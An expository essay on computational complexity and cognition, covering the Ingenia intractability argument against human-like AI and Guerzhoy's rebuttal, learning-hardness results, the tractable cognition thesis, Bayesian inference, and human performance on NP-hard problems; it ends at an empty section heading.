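Unlike the planning theorems, which are about how much work a planner has to do, another argument is about how much work it takes to build a mind. Finding a program that thinks like a person might take far too long, even if every thought a person has takes little computation.

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that nobody can feasibly find a human-like program by machine learning. They grant that cognition is a form of computation, so such a program exists in principle, but they conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy". They are arguing against the companies that call human-level AI inevitable and the psychologists who treat trained networks as models of the mind.

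### Dr. Ingenia's task

The argument begins with a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation with something a person did in it. Van Rooij and colleagues make the job as easy as they can:

- The data are perfect, with no errors, bias or missing context, whereas real engineers mostly use text scraped from the internet.
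- Dr. Ingenia can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, free of charge.
- A suitable program exists and fits in the available memory.
- That program may run fast. The theorem would therefore hold even if minds solve only tractable problems, a thesis van Rooij defends elsewhere.
- The AI only has to match people slightly better than chance would, and the method only has to produce such an AI occasionally.

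If the task is intractable even under these conditions, they argue, it must be at least as hard for real engineers.

### The formal problem

Van Rooij and colleagues call the task AI-by-Learning. They write situations as strings of *n* bits and behaviours as strings of *m* bits. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours a person might show in situation *s*. The problem is then:

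- *Given:* a whole number *K*, and a way of drawing samples from a distribution D of situations and behaviours.
- *Find:* a description, of length at most *K*, of an algorithm A that with probability at least δ(*n*) satisfies

Pr[A(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*).

The fraction |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| is the chance level. If ten behaviours out of a thousand suit each situation, a random choice is suitable 1% of the time. The algorithm has to beat this by ε(*n*), and the probability δ(*n*) allows for unlucky samples.

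Both δ and ε can be tiny, provided they are *non-negligible*, meaning that for some fixed *d* they are at least 1/*n*ᵈ once *n* is large enough. For example, with *d* = 3, situations of 100 bits and two possible behaviours, one of them suitable, an algorithm would need to be right only 50.0001% of the time, and the learning method would need to find such an algorithm only once in a million attempts.

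The Ingenia theorem states that AI-by-Learning is intractable. Like most intractability results, it is conditional. It assumes that some problems in NP have no fast randomised algorithm, whereas a fast learning method would give one for every problem in NP. Theorists consider that about as unlikely as P equalling NP.

### Telling perfect prediction from guesswork

The proof relies on a result in Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, about a problem that van Rooij and colleagues call Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a way of sampling *n*-bit strings, each with a label of 0 or 1, and a size limit *k*. One of two things is guaranteed to be true, and the problem is to determine which:

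- *Yes:* some polynomial-time program of size *k* gives the right label every time.
- *No:* every program of size up to *k* · *n*ᵃ, however slow, gives the right label with probability at most 1/2 + 2^(−*n*^(1−*c*)).

Here *c* is any positive constant, and *a* is 1/(log log *n*)^O(1), which shrinks very slowly towards zero as *n* grows. With *c* = 1/2 and *n* = 10,000, the best possible advantage over guessing in the No case is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. Van Rooij and colleagues need only the weaker version in which the size limit is *k* in both cases.

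Hirahara proves that distinguishing perfection from guesswork is NP-hard, though it seems as if it should be easy. The proof starts from a puzzle that one can picture as a vault with rules about who may open it. Suppose the vault opens when at least one of Ann and Bob is present and at least one of Bob and Carl is present. Bob can then open it alone. With many people and complicated rules, finding the smallest group that can open the vault is NP-hard, and so is finding a group reasonably close to the smallest size.

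Hirahara turns this puzzle into a prediction task. Each example has a random bit as its label. Secret sharing splits the label into pieces, one per person. Any group that can open the vault can reconstruct the label from its pieces, while the pieces of any other group carry no information about it. In the example, Ann and Bob could hold one random bit, and Bob and Carl another, chosen so that the two bits differ exactly when the label is 1. Each person's piece is disguised with that person's long random key, which stays the same in every example. The input string contains all the disguised pieces.

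A program can therefore recover every label if it stores the keys of a group that can open the vault. If such a group is small, the program is short. If only large groups can open the vault, a short program can't hold enough keys, because random strings can't be compressed. The pieces it can read contain no information about the label, and the others are indistinguishable from noise, so it can barely do better than guessing. Anyone who could quickly tell the Yes case from the No case could therefore approximately solve the vault puzzle, and even that is NP-hard.

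The difficulty depends on the size limit. As Hirahara points out, it is easy to find *some* rule that fits the data. The label depends only on whether a certain selection of the input bits contains an odd or even number of 1s, and Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, finds a suitable selection in polynomial time. It is hard to determine whether a program within the size limit can also fit the data.

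Writing down the selection takes about *n* bits, one for each bit of input. In the No case every program of size *k* · *n*ᵃ fails, so *k* must be smaller than *n*. The instances are therefore hard only if the program must be shorter than a single one of its inputs. If Dr. Ingenia had enough memory to store one situation and a little extra code, none of these instances would be hard.

### From a learner to a contradiction

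The reduction from Perfect-vs-Chance to AI-by-Learning is short. Suppose some method M solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time. The following procedure would then solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat the strings as situations, the labels as behaviours, and the size limit *k* as *K*.
2. Run M many times, on new samples each time, and keep the algorithms it produces.
3. Test each algorithm on further samples by counting how often it gives the right label.
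4. If the best one does non-negligibly better than chance, answer Yes. Otherwise answer No.

In the Yes case, a perfect program exists, so each run of M has a non-negligible probability of producing an algorithm that beats chance. A polynomial number of runs makes at least one success very likely. In the No case, no program within the size limit can beat chance by more than a negligible amount, so any algorithm M produces will fail the test.

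The number of test samples also stays polynomial. It grows with the inverse square of the advantage, so detecting an advantage of one in a thousand takes roughly a million samples. The procedure would therefore be a fast randomised algorithm for an NP-hard problem.

This is correct as a theorem about learning from *any* distribution. But step 1 is legitimate only if M works on vaults and secret keys as well as on human behaviour.

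### Why current AI looks successful

Van Rooij and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion may seem to conflict with everyday experience of AI. They reply that every existing system came from a procedure that either ran in reasonable time or stopped early, and that no such procedure solves an intractable problem. They argue that existing systems must therefore have failed at AI-by-Learning and must behave unlike people in exponentially many situations.

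They argue that the systems seem human-like because people test them on too few situations, and because AI researchers mistake beating the previous best score for accuracy. They write that anyone who finds an AI very human-like is "not testing it critically enough". They cite a study of speech recognition by Federico Adolfi and colleagues, in which neural networks matched people in some respects and failed badly in others. They also cite work by Vittoria Dentella and colleagues, who found weaknesses in language models by testing them on less common aspects of language. They expect claims of human-likeness and debunkings to keep alternating.

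Van Rooij and colleagues also reject the idea of building a mind piece by piece. If engineers could quickly build and join models of language, perception and reasoning, they could quickly build the whole mind, which the theorem rules out. The researchers also apply their conclusion to each of these capacities separately, because people can use language or reason about an unlimited range of situations.

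Their argument against inevitability is more modest. They say that anyone who claims a search is bound to succeed in practice needs a fast procedure that provably finds its target, and the theorem shows that there is none. This is a fair reply to anyone who says that machine learning can learn any behaviour. But most forecasts of human-level AI rest on trends in what systems can do, and people can expect a method to work without proof that it must.

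The explanation of current AI has a more serious flaw, because it assumes that a method that fails to solve a *problem* must also fail on a particular *instance*. Programs quickly solve many instances of satisfiability, and a learning method that fails on some distributions may likewise succeed on the one that describes people. Bad results in careful tests don't confirm the explanation either, since too little data or a poorly chosen method would also produce them.

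### Guerzhoy's objection

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, traces the error to the use of D for two different things. In the description of Dr. Ingenia's task, D is the distribution of human situations and behaviours, but in the proof it is any distribution that a program can sample in polynomial time. The appendix requires the learner to work "regardless of the distribution".

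If D can be any such distribution, the proof can work, but "AI-by-Learning" is the wrong name for the general problem of learning an efficiently computable rule from examples. Computer scientists have known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984 that some such rules can't feasibly be learned. If D is the human distribution, the name fits, but van Rooij and colleagues haven't reduced Perfect-vs-Chance to that problem. A learner that works on human behaviour might fail on Hirahara's distributions, in which case there would be no contradiction.

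The theorem establishes that every fast learning method fails on some distribution. The conclusion about AI requires that every fast learning method fails on the human one. (Compare "every key fails to open some lock" with "there is a lock that no key opens".)

To show that the argument is flawed, Guerzhoy replaces "human-like AI" in it with "recognising the images in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, because all the argument assumes about D is that a program can sample it quickly. The argument would then imply that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable, but Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network to do it in 2012. Guerzhoy concedes a remote possibility that they managed an intractable task, so he adds an example that is clearly tractable, learning to tell whether an image's average brightness is above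 or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. The same argument would imply that this is intractable too.

For an equally simple example from language, suppose an English text breaks off partway and the only suitable behaviour is to continue with the word the author wrote. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a random guess has a 1 in 50,000 chance of being right. A program that always answers "the" is right about one time in twenty. This program easily meets the standard in AI-by-Learning for this distribution, although van Rooij and colleagues say that existing AI systems fail to meet that standard and that their argument covers language.

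The argument also fails to establish a lower bound on the real difficulty. Perfect data and a low pass mark make Dr. Ingenia's task easier than a real engineer's, but having to handle every distribution makes it harder. Guerzhoy notes that nobody has shown that the task is easier overall. He compares the argument to calling one particular satisfiability instance intractable because satisfiability is NP-complete. That instance might have only two literals in each clause, which would make it solvable in polynomial time.

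### Three barriers to a repair

One might try to repair the proof by making it about human behaviour specifically. Guerzhoy sees three obstacles.

A proof would first need a mathematical definition of "human-like", because a reduction can't map instances of a hard problem onto an unspecified distribution. Human behaviour is varied, but it has too much structure for D to be treated as almost arbitrary. For example, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and the photographs they look at have the regularities of natural scenes. Requiring only that a program can sample D quickly doesn't capture this structure, since it also allows distributions whose "behaviour" is the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input in a way nobody knows how to reverse.

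If the definition picked out exactly one distribution, learning it couldn't count as intractable, for the same reason that a single yes-or-no question can't be undecidable. If human behaviour comes from some program A, as van Rooij and colleagues grant, a trivial "learner" that ignores the data and prints A would succeed, even though nobody knows how to write it. A proof of intractability would need a family of distributions that all count as human-like and are varied enough to encode a hard problem.

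The second approach is to look for a hard part within human behaviour. People can follow instructions, including instructions for encrypting a message, so perhaps some of their behaviour is as hard to learn as a cipher. Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads, because their working memory is so limited. They can do more with pen and paper, but then the intermediate steps may appear in the data and make learning easier. Somebody who hides those steps can create an unlearnable task. For instance, no AI can predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret, random, single-use key, but nobody would count this as a failure to be human-like. Guerzhoy also suggests that most of the algorithms people run may already exist as Python code, which the learner could copy if it were in the training data. A repair of this kind would have to show that the hard part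 of human behaviour is interesting in its own right.

The third obstacle is *inductive bias*, a learning method's tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the data equally well. Without such a preference, learning is impossible. Suppose a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each of four inputs, and a learner has seen three of the answers. Two rules fit, and they disagree about the fourth. The "no free lunch" theorems generalise this by showing that, averaged over all possible rules, no learning method does better than any other on cases it hasn't seen. But learners don't encounter all possible rules equally often in the real world. The network that succeeded on ImageNet was a convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns everywhere in an image. This bias is poor for ciphers but good for photographs, because an ear looks much the same wherever it appears in the image.

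The Ingenia proof allows learning methods with any inductive bias, so inductive bias isn't itself a flaw in the proof. But such a bias explains how learning one structured distribution can be feasible when learning all distributions isn't. A proof about human behaviour would have to rule out every bias that might suit that behaviour. Guerzhoy accepts that nobody may ever find a good bias for human-level AI, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved such AI inevitable. He claims only that they haven't proved it intractable.

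The disagreement has continued. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) sorts arguments against language models by the kind of limit they appeal to, such as uncomputability, intractability or unlearnability, and uses the Ingenia proof to illustrate how formalising an argument can expose a flaw. In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), van Rooij and Guest still call AI systems decoys and cite the 2024 paper in support. Radboud University's announcement of the article quoted van Rooij's warning that researchers can't rely on AI "as if it's a cheat code".

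### Older hardness results and deep learning

Long before deep learning became popular, computer scientists proved that learning can be intractable. Most of these results use *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, a model Valiant introduced in 1984. The learner sees examples labelled by an unknown rule from a known class. It must, with high probability, find a rule that is nearly always right, whatever distribution the examples come from.

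How hard a rule is to learn depends on the form the learner's answer may take. In *proper* learning, the answer must have the same form as the unknown rule. Leonard Pitt and Valiant proved in 1988 that proper learning is NP-hard for rules that are true when all the conditions in at least one of *k* lists hold, even when *k* is fixed at two. The same rules are easy to learn if the answer may take a different logical form.

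Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved a similar result about neural networks, also in 1988. Their network has three units, two feeding into a third, and each switches on when a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. They showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether any choice of weights makes the network fit a given set of examples. They also described a task that is hard to train one network to do but becomes easy with a more powerful representation, and they stressed the importance of choosing a network that suits the problem.

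In *improper* learning, the learner can output any fast program, so allowing a different form of answer can't make a hard problem easier. In 1989, Michael Kearns and Valiant used public-key cryptography to show that some rules are still hard to learn. Anyone with a public key can encrypt messages, and so can produce as many examples as they like of encrypted messages, each labelled with one bit of the original. Someone with the private key can compute the label quickly, so a short, fast rule exists. A learner that could predict the label even slightly better than guessing would break the cipher. Kearns and Valiant concluded that if standard ciphers such as RSA are secure, no fast method can learn all Boolean formulas, all finite-state machines or all threshold networks of a certain small depth.

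This supports van Rooij and colleagues on one point, because the cryptographic hard instances remain even when the program can be longer than its input, whereas those behind the Ingenia theorem disappear. If the ciphers are secure, learning from arbitrary distributions is therefore intractable even without a tight limit on program size. The security of the ciphers is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

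Replacing that assumption with NP-hardness looks very difficult. Hirahara calls his result a step between proper and improper learning. He notes that raising the factor *n*ᵃ in the No case to 1.01*n* would settle a major open question about whether NP problems that are hard in the worst case are also hard on average. Hirahara and Nanashima (2026) have since raised the corresponding factor for a problem related to the vault puzzle close to what they believe is the maximum.

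Deep learning's success left these theorems intact but refuted the practical lesson one might have drawn from Blum and Rivest, that training neural networks on interesting data is hopeless. Their theorem concerns a tiny network that has to fit every example exactly, on the worst possible data. Engineers use networks with far more units, accept some errors and train on real-world data. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues found that standard networks could fit 50,000 small images perfectly even with random labels, so finding weights that fit the data was no longer the obstacle for networks of that size.

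The cryptographic results are different because nobody knows how to get around them with a larger network. Success with photographs and text isn't evidence against them, because photographs and text aren't ciphertexts. To refute their underlying assumption, somebody would have to train a network to recover bits of RSA-encrypted messages from examples made with the public key alone.

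## The view that minds solve only tractable problems

*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) imagines a customer who wants the best possible salad from a salad bar. Sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple may each taste good but be terrible together, so the customer has to judge whole combinations. Thirty ingredients allow about a billion salads, and imagining them all at one per second would take 34 years. Real customers take a minute or two, so a psychologist who claims that they find the best possible combination has misdescribed what they do.

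The *tractable cognition thesis* applies this reasoning to the whole mind. It holds that because brains are finite and people think quickly, any theory on which people solve an intractable problem must be wrong about which problem they solve. Supporters accept the hardness theorems about planning, but conclude that the formal problem is too general and that people solve some easier version of it, rather than that minds run intractable algorithms.

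### From logic to a general thesis

In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), the philosopher Christopher Cherniak argued against the idea that a rational person's beliefs must all be consistent. The obvious way to check consistency is a truth table, which needs 2ⁿ rows for *n* independent statements. Cherniak imagined a computer that checks each row in the time light takes to cross a proton. It couldn't finish the table for 138 statements in twenty billion years.

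*Tractable Cognition* (van Rooij, 2003) compares how psychologists and computer scientists have reacted to such results. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater rejected logic-based theories of everyday reasoning because checking consistency is difficult. They preferred theories based on probability, though they admitted that these have the same problem. Hector Levesque argued in 1988 for adjusting logic until it gave a realistic model of human reasoning. Others kept their theories and assumed that people use heuristics to compute the answers.

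Van Rooij sides with Levesque. She argues that one intractability result can't refute a whole framework but does show that a particular theory needs narrowing. Marcello Frixione had generalised this in 2001 by proposing that every cognitive function can be computed in polynomial time. Van Rooij named his version the P-Cognition thesis and proposed a looser one, which she developed further in a 2008 article. A table in van Rooij (2018) lists more than a dozen theories that researchers have called intractable, including Bylander's work on planning and theories of language, vision, similarity and decision-making.

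### Visual search

John Tsotsos applied complexity theory to vision in the late 1980s. In one of his tasks, the visual system has to decide whether an image matches a target. For each pixel, it has the difference in brightness between image and target, and the product of the two brightnesses, which serves as a measure of correlation. A match needs a low total difference and a high total correlation.

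If the system knows which pixels to compare, it can add up the numbers. Without that guidance, it must find out whether *any* subset of the pixels meets both standards, and even a 25-pixel image has more than 33 million subsets. Tsotsos proved that this unguided version is NP-hard. He concluded that the time it takes grows exponentially with the number of pixels, and that human vision must therefore use knowledge of the target to narrow the search.

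Paul Kube showed that the claim about pixels was wrong. His method goes through the pixels one at a time and keeps a table of the highest correlation achievable for each possible total difference. Its running time is proportional to the highest brightness value times the square of the number of pixels. For 1,000 pixels and brightness values up to 255, that is about 255 million steps, whereas an exhaustive search would have to check 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets. The general problem is still NP-hard because it allows brightness values with any number of digits, but the values that eyes encounter have only a few. In reply, Tsotsos admitted that his way of putting the point "sweeps much under the rug".

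Vision may well use knowledge of the target, and there is plenty of other evidence on that question, but the NP-hardness proof doesn't show that it does. The proof doesn't identify which feature of the input makes the problem hard, and that feature may always be small in real life.

### Fixed-parameter tractability

Van Rooij's looser thesis uses a branch of complexity theory, developed mainly by Rod Downey and Michael Fellows, that measures the effect of such features separately. For example, a program can check whether *k* guards are enough for the museum that wants a guard at an end of every corridor. The program picks any unguarded corridor, tries a guard at each end in turn, and for each choice repeats the process with another unguarded corridor. Each sequence of choices ends after at most *k* guards, so the program explores at most about 2ᵏ arrangements. If each takes about *n* steps,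 where *n* is the size of the museum, the total is about 2ᵏ × *n* steps.

| Guards (*k*) | Size (*n*) | Steps | Time at a billion steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 32,000 | 0.00003 seconds |
| 5 | 1,000,000 | 32 million | 0.03 seconds |
| 20 | 1,000 | 1 billion | 1 second |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10³³ | 40 million billion years |

The method is still practical if the museum is a thousand times bigger, but it becomes far too slow if the number of guards rises from 5 to 100. A cruder method that tries every set of five among 1,000 possible positions would have to check about eight trillion sets.

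A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* for a feature *k* if some algorithm solves it on inputs of size *n* in at most *f*(*k*) × *n*ᶜ steps, where *f* can be any function of *k* and *c* is a constant. The number of steps may grow exponentially with *k*, but only polynomially with *n*. Not every NP-hard problem has such an algorithm. If the museum needs every junction to have a guard either on it or one corridor away, theorists believe that no algorithm can confine the exponential growth to the number of guards.

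The P-Cognition thesis requires psychologists to reject any theory on which people solve the museum problem. Van Rooij's version, the FPT-Cognition thesis, allows such a theory if *k* is small in everyday life.

One of van Rooij's examples is Paul Thagard's theory of how jurors and others settle on a coherent set of beliefs. A person should accept both or neither of two statements that fit together, and exactly one of two that conflict. The task is to satisfy as many of these constraints as possible, giving more weight to the important ones. This is NP-hard, but van Rooij found an algorithm whose running time grows like 2ᵏ × *n*³, where *k* is the number of conflicts and *n* is the number of statements. For 100 statements, that is roughly 32 million steps with five conflicts and about 10¹⁵ with 30.

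The looser thesis is less exact, because "small" has no mathematical definition. Any solvable problem is fixed-parameter tractable if one takes the input size *n* itself as the parameter. Psychologists therefore have to find out which features are small in practice. In *Identifying Sources of Intractability in Cognitive Models*, van Rooij, Evans and colleagues illustrate this search with a theory that people draw analogies by matching the objects and relations in one situation to those in another. *Why is a raven like a writing desk* derives from this work the prediction that people should find good analogies quickly when a match involves few objects, and do worse as the number grows. That prediction is reasonable but not very distinctive, since the strain of keeping more objects in memory would also make people do worse.

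### Bayesian inference and abduction

Theories based on probability are popular in psychology, and intractability affects them as much as it affects logic. They often use a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of facts linked by probabilities. A network might link flu and hay fever to fever and sneezing. *Inference* means computing how likely one fact is, given others.

In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard by translating 3-SAT problems into such networks. Each variable becomes a fair coin toss, each clause becomes a node that is true when at least one of its literals is true, and a final node is true when every clause is true. The final node has a nonzero probability of being true exactly when some assignment satisfies all the clauses.

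Three years later, Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that rough estimates don't help in general. Always estimating a probability as 0.5 keeps the error within 0.5, but guaranteeing any smaller error is NP-hard.

Suppose a fast program could estimate probabilities with a guaranteed error below 0.5. One could use it to estimate how likely the first letter is to be true, given that the final fact is true. If the estimate is 0.5 or more, the real probability must be above zero, so some satisfying assignment makes that letter true. If the estimate is lower, the real probability must be below one, so some satisfying assignment makes the letter false. One can then fix the first letter accordingly, do the same for the second, and so on. This produces a satisfying assignment if one exists, and the result is easy to check, so the program would solve 3-SAT.

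*Abduction* is reasoning from observations to their best explanation, as when a doctor infers a disease from symptoms. In the Bayesian version, the task is to find the most probable assignment of true or false to each hypothesis in a set, given the observations. Solomon Shimony proved in 1994 that this is NP-hard too. Ashraf Abdelbar and Sandra Hedetniemi showed in 1998 that even finding an explanation whose probability is close to the highest is NP-hard.

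### Whether "approximate" removes the difficulty

Psychologists who use Bayesian models usually know that exact inference is intractable, and many reply that the mind only approximates it. In 2011 Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij argued in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* that this reply is not enough. In the abduction problem, even finding an explanation whose probability is at least *q* is NP-hard, for any *q* between 0 and 1. A theorist who requires only a good enough explanation, rather than the best one, may therefore still be describing an intractable problem.

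This may seem strange to anyone who has seen an approximate algorithm work well. Kwisthout and colleagues explain that the algorithm works well on some inputs, while the psychological theory covers every input. They recommend identifying the inputs people face and restricting the theory to those.

One such restriction is on how tangled the network is. If the network is shaped like a tree, each fact separates it into independent parts, so a program can start at the outer branches and pass its results inwards. *Tree-width* measures how far a network is from this shape. Kwisthout (2016) notes in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* that exact inference is tractable if both tree-width and the number of values each variable can take are limited, so there is no need to approximate in that case.

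The meaning of "approximate" also matters. Computer scientists usually mean that an answer's value is within some bound of the best value, but Kwisthout (2015) asks whether this is the right meaning for Bayesian explanations. Two diagnoses with nothing in common can be almost equally probable, so a patient might not regard one as an approximation of the other.

Van Rooij treats approximation algorithms, which come with such a bound, differently from heuristics. If an approximation is good enough for the mind, she argues, the theory should state the approximate problem as the one people solve. If people use a heuristic, what they compute is whatever the heuristic produces, and the original problem no longer describes their thinking. Someone who believes that intelligence needs only satisfactory answers can accept this, but it is a serious concession for someone who claims that people are Bayesian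 reasoners. The philosopher Levy (2023), in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are Epistemically Rational*, considers the idea that the mind approximates Bayesian rationality to be mistaken on a reasonable understanding of "approximation".

Kwisthout and colleagues are right that calling a model approximate doesn't make it tractable. They don't claim that people's approximations are bad, and the theorems they cite couldn't show that, because those theorems concern all possible networks.

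Some psychologists hold that evolution has equipped people with shortcuts suited to their surroundings, or with separate mental modules for separate tasks. In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (2020), Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues reply that such proposals only move the intractability from the mind to evolution, which then has to find the right shortcuts or modules. Eric Holloway makes a similar objection in Mind Matters' *An Alternative to the Tractable Cognition Thesis*. He argues that even if people have a fast method for each instance they solve, somebody or something had to find those methods, and no algorithm can do that in general. He concludes that minds solve NP-complete problems quickly by creating information.

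Evolution only had to find methods that worked well enough in the environments our ancestors lived in. Both arguments assume it had to solve a general problem, but a proof that finding good methods is hard in general doesn't show how hard it was in those environments.

### People facing NP-hard tasks

Experiments on the travelling-salesman problem show what people do when they face an NP-hard problem directly. The goal is to find the shortest round trip through a set of points. In 1996, James MacGregor and Thomas Ormerod asked people to draw tours on maps of 10 or 20 points. Ten years later, Matthew Dry and colleagues used maps with 10 to 120 points. People's tours were typically about 1% longer than the shortest on the small maps and about 11% longer on the largest. The time people took grew roughly in proportion to the number of points.

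These results are consistent with the tractable cognition thesis, because people don't have to solve anything intractable to find good tours. Finding the *shortest* tour is NP-hard, but people usually don't find it on large maps. Sanjeev Arora proved in the 1990s that, on a flat map, a polynomial-time algorithm can get within any chosen percentage of the shortest tour.

In the knapsack problem, each item has a value and a weight, and the goal is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Murawski and Bossaerts (2016), in *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, gave 20 people eight instances of this problem on a computer, with two attempts at each and four minutes per attempt. They paid people more for selections closer to the highest possible value.

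People found the best selection in 37.4% of attempts. On average they tried only 14 different selections, while an average instance had 1,381 ways of filling the knapsack. Random search would have succeeded about 10% of the time. The selections people submitted were worth 97.4% of the maximum on average, compared with 85.3% for a randomly filled knapsack.

Success varied from 2.7% on the hardest instance to 74.4% on the easiest, and Murawski and Bossaerts compared this variation with several formal measures of difficulty. One measure, Sahni-*k*, is based on the *greedy* method, which keeps adding the item with the highest value per kilogram that still fits. Sahni-*k* is the smallest number of items one must choose in advance for the greedy method to find the best selection. For example, if the limit is 10 kg and there is one 6 kg item worth $9 and two 5 kg items worth $6 each, the greedy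 method takes the 6 kg item and has no room for another, although the two lighter items are worth $12 together. If one chooses either 5 kg item first, the greedy method adds the other, so Sahni-*k* is 1.

People's success fell as Sahni-*k* rose and as the number of items rose. In an earlier study, 124 people showed the same decline with Sahni-*k* on the same instances. Success did not follow the size of the input to dynamic programming, the table-based technique Kube used for visual matching. Murawski and Bossaerts hadn't expected it to, because the technique needs about 109 bits of memory for their first instance, much more than people can keep in mind. Sahni-*k* is based on a method that people do seem to use, at least at the start, since their first choices tended to be the items with the highest value per kilogram. With only eight instances, though, it is hard to separate the effect of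 Sahni-*k* from other sources of difficulty, such as awkward arithmetic.

People came *closer* to the maximum value on the instances where fewer of them found the best selection. An instance can be hard to solve exactly but easy to solve approximately, so success rates alone would understate human performance. Of the people who found the best selection on their first attempt, 31% failed to find it on their second, which suggests that many hadn't realised they had found it. This fits the theory, because adding up a selection's value is quick, but checking that no other selection is worth more is hard.

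Sahni-*k* applies only to the knapsack problem. Researchers at Melbourne, including Pablo Franco, Karlo Doroc, Murawski and Bossaerts, have since tested a measure that works for different problems. *Computational cognitive requirements of random decision problems*, by Yadav, Bossaerts and Murawski, describes experiments in which each person solved instances of either the knapsack, travelling salesman or satisfiability problem. Each instance was a yes-or-no question, such as whether a tour shorter than a given limit exists.

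The measure depends on how demanding the question is. With a generous limit, nearly every random instance has a suitable tour, and with a very tight one almost none does. Between these extremes is a *solvability threshold*, where either answer is plausible. According to the University of Melbourne's *Human performance on random instances of NP-complete problems*, computers find instances near this threshold hard. People were also less accurate and slower the closer an instance was to the threshold, and the pattern was similar for all three problems. This is better evidence that people and computers find the same instances hard than the Sahni-*k* result is, because the measure doesn't assume a particular method.

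The match is not universal. *Tractability and the computational mind* reviews studies of how people form categories, understand sentences and reason about each other. In several of them, the thesis fails if "tractable" means solvable in polynomial time but holds if it means fixed-parameter tractable. In one case of social reasoning, the tasks people found difficult were not the ones classed as hard in complexity theory.

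### Worst cases and small inputs

Critics object that NP-hardness describes the worst case, which people may rarely meet. Van Rooij answers that the worst case does happen, because if it didn't, people would be solving a narrower problem, which has its own worst case and needs its own analysis. She adds that the worst case and the average case often lead to the same conclusion. For example, searching through all subsets of *n* items for a particular one takes 2ⁿ steps at worst and half as many on average.

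That example concerns one search method, though, and for some problems the worst case differs greatly from the average case. Her first answer is stronger, but it doesn't cover a theory that is right about nearly every instance and wrong about a few hard ones. In the knapsack experiment, people failed in most attempts, so "people find the best selection" is a bad theory. If they had failed in one attempt in a thousand, most psychologists would have kept the theory and noted the exceptions. A worst-case theorem doesn't distinguish between the two.

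Another objection is that brains often deal with small inputs. Van Rooij agrees that intractability doesn't matter for small inputs, but they have to be very small. At 10,000 steps a second, an algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps needs a tenth of a second for *n* = 10, nearly two minutes for *n* = 20 and more than a day for *n* = 30. The objection therefore covers choosing among ten items but not checking a new belief against everything else a person knows.

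Neurons work in parallel, but this doesn't help much with a search that takes 2ⁿ steps for n items. Doubling the number of processors lets the search handle only one more item in the same time. Even if each of the brain's 86 billion neurons were a separate processor, the search could handle only about 36 more items than it could with one processor.

No single experiment can count against the thesis, which serves mainly as a rule for choosing between theories. If people turned out to be good at a task that psychologists had modelled as intractable, van Rooij would conclude that the model was wrong or that the definition of "tractable" was too strict. She does accept that it would count against the framework behind the thesis if psychologists failed over a long period to find tractable descriptions of what people do. Such a failure would support the view that thinking is not computation at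 all.

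## The view that search without guarantees is enough

Supporters of the tractable cognition thesis narrow a problem until some algorithm can solve every instance of it. Supporters of an older view in AI keep the general problem and accept that some instances may go unsolved. They hold that intelligence means doing well on most of the cases one meets, so a theorem about the worst case matters only if bad cases are common. Their view therefore depends on how hard practical instances are, and most of the evidence on that comes from programs for planning and satisfiability.

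### Satisficing and heuristic search

Herbert Simon, who worked in both economics and AI, introduced the word *satisficing* in the 1950s for choosing the first option that is good enough. Someone selling a house, for instance, can set a minimum price and accept the first offer that reaches it, without working out what every possible buyer might pay. Simon called such a minimum an *aspiration level*. Satisficing planning, which accepts any valid plan, takes its name from this idea.

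Newell and Simon (1976), in their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture*, gave a more general account of problem solving. They define a problem as a way to generate candidate solutions and a test that recognises a correct one. Their *heuristic search hypothesis* is that people and computers solve problems by generating candidates and modifying them until one passes the test. Neither has time to generate every candidate, so intelligence lies in generating promising ones early. They presented the hypothesis as a generalisation from twenty years of experience with programs, not as a theorem.

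Newell and Simon use school algebra as one example. To solve 7*x* + 3 = 2*x* + 18, a program could try numbers at random. A better program subtracts 2*x* from both sides, then subtracts 3, then divides by 5, and reaches *x* = 3 without a wrong step. This works because equations have a structure that the program can use. They argued that if solutions were scattered at random among the candidates, no method could do better than chance. Their view therefore implies that search will fail on problems with no detectable pattern, and it is compatible with all the hardness theorems.

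Newell and Simon were too pessimistic about computers that search far more than people do. They thought brute force was unpromising because chess grandmasters seldom considered more than a hundred branches, while programs of the time sometimes considered a million and still played worse. In 1997, a machine that examined about 200 million positions a second beat the world champion. But it still relied on heuristics to judge positions, because it couldn't search to the end of the game.

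Newell and Simon also thought that the demand for guarantees had held back automated theorem proving. Researchers resisted heuristics they couldn't prove complete, and changed their minds only after exponentially growing searches had repeatedly made their programs fail. But without guarantees it is less clear what counts as success. "Success can be guaranteed by setting aspiration levels low", they wrote, and failure by setting them high.

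### The best program for a given machine

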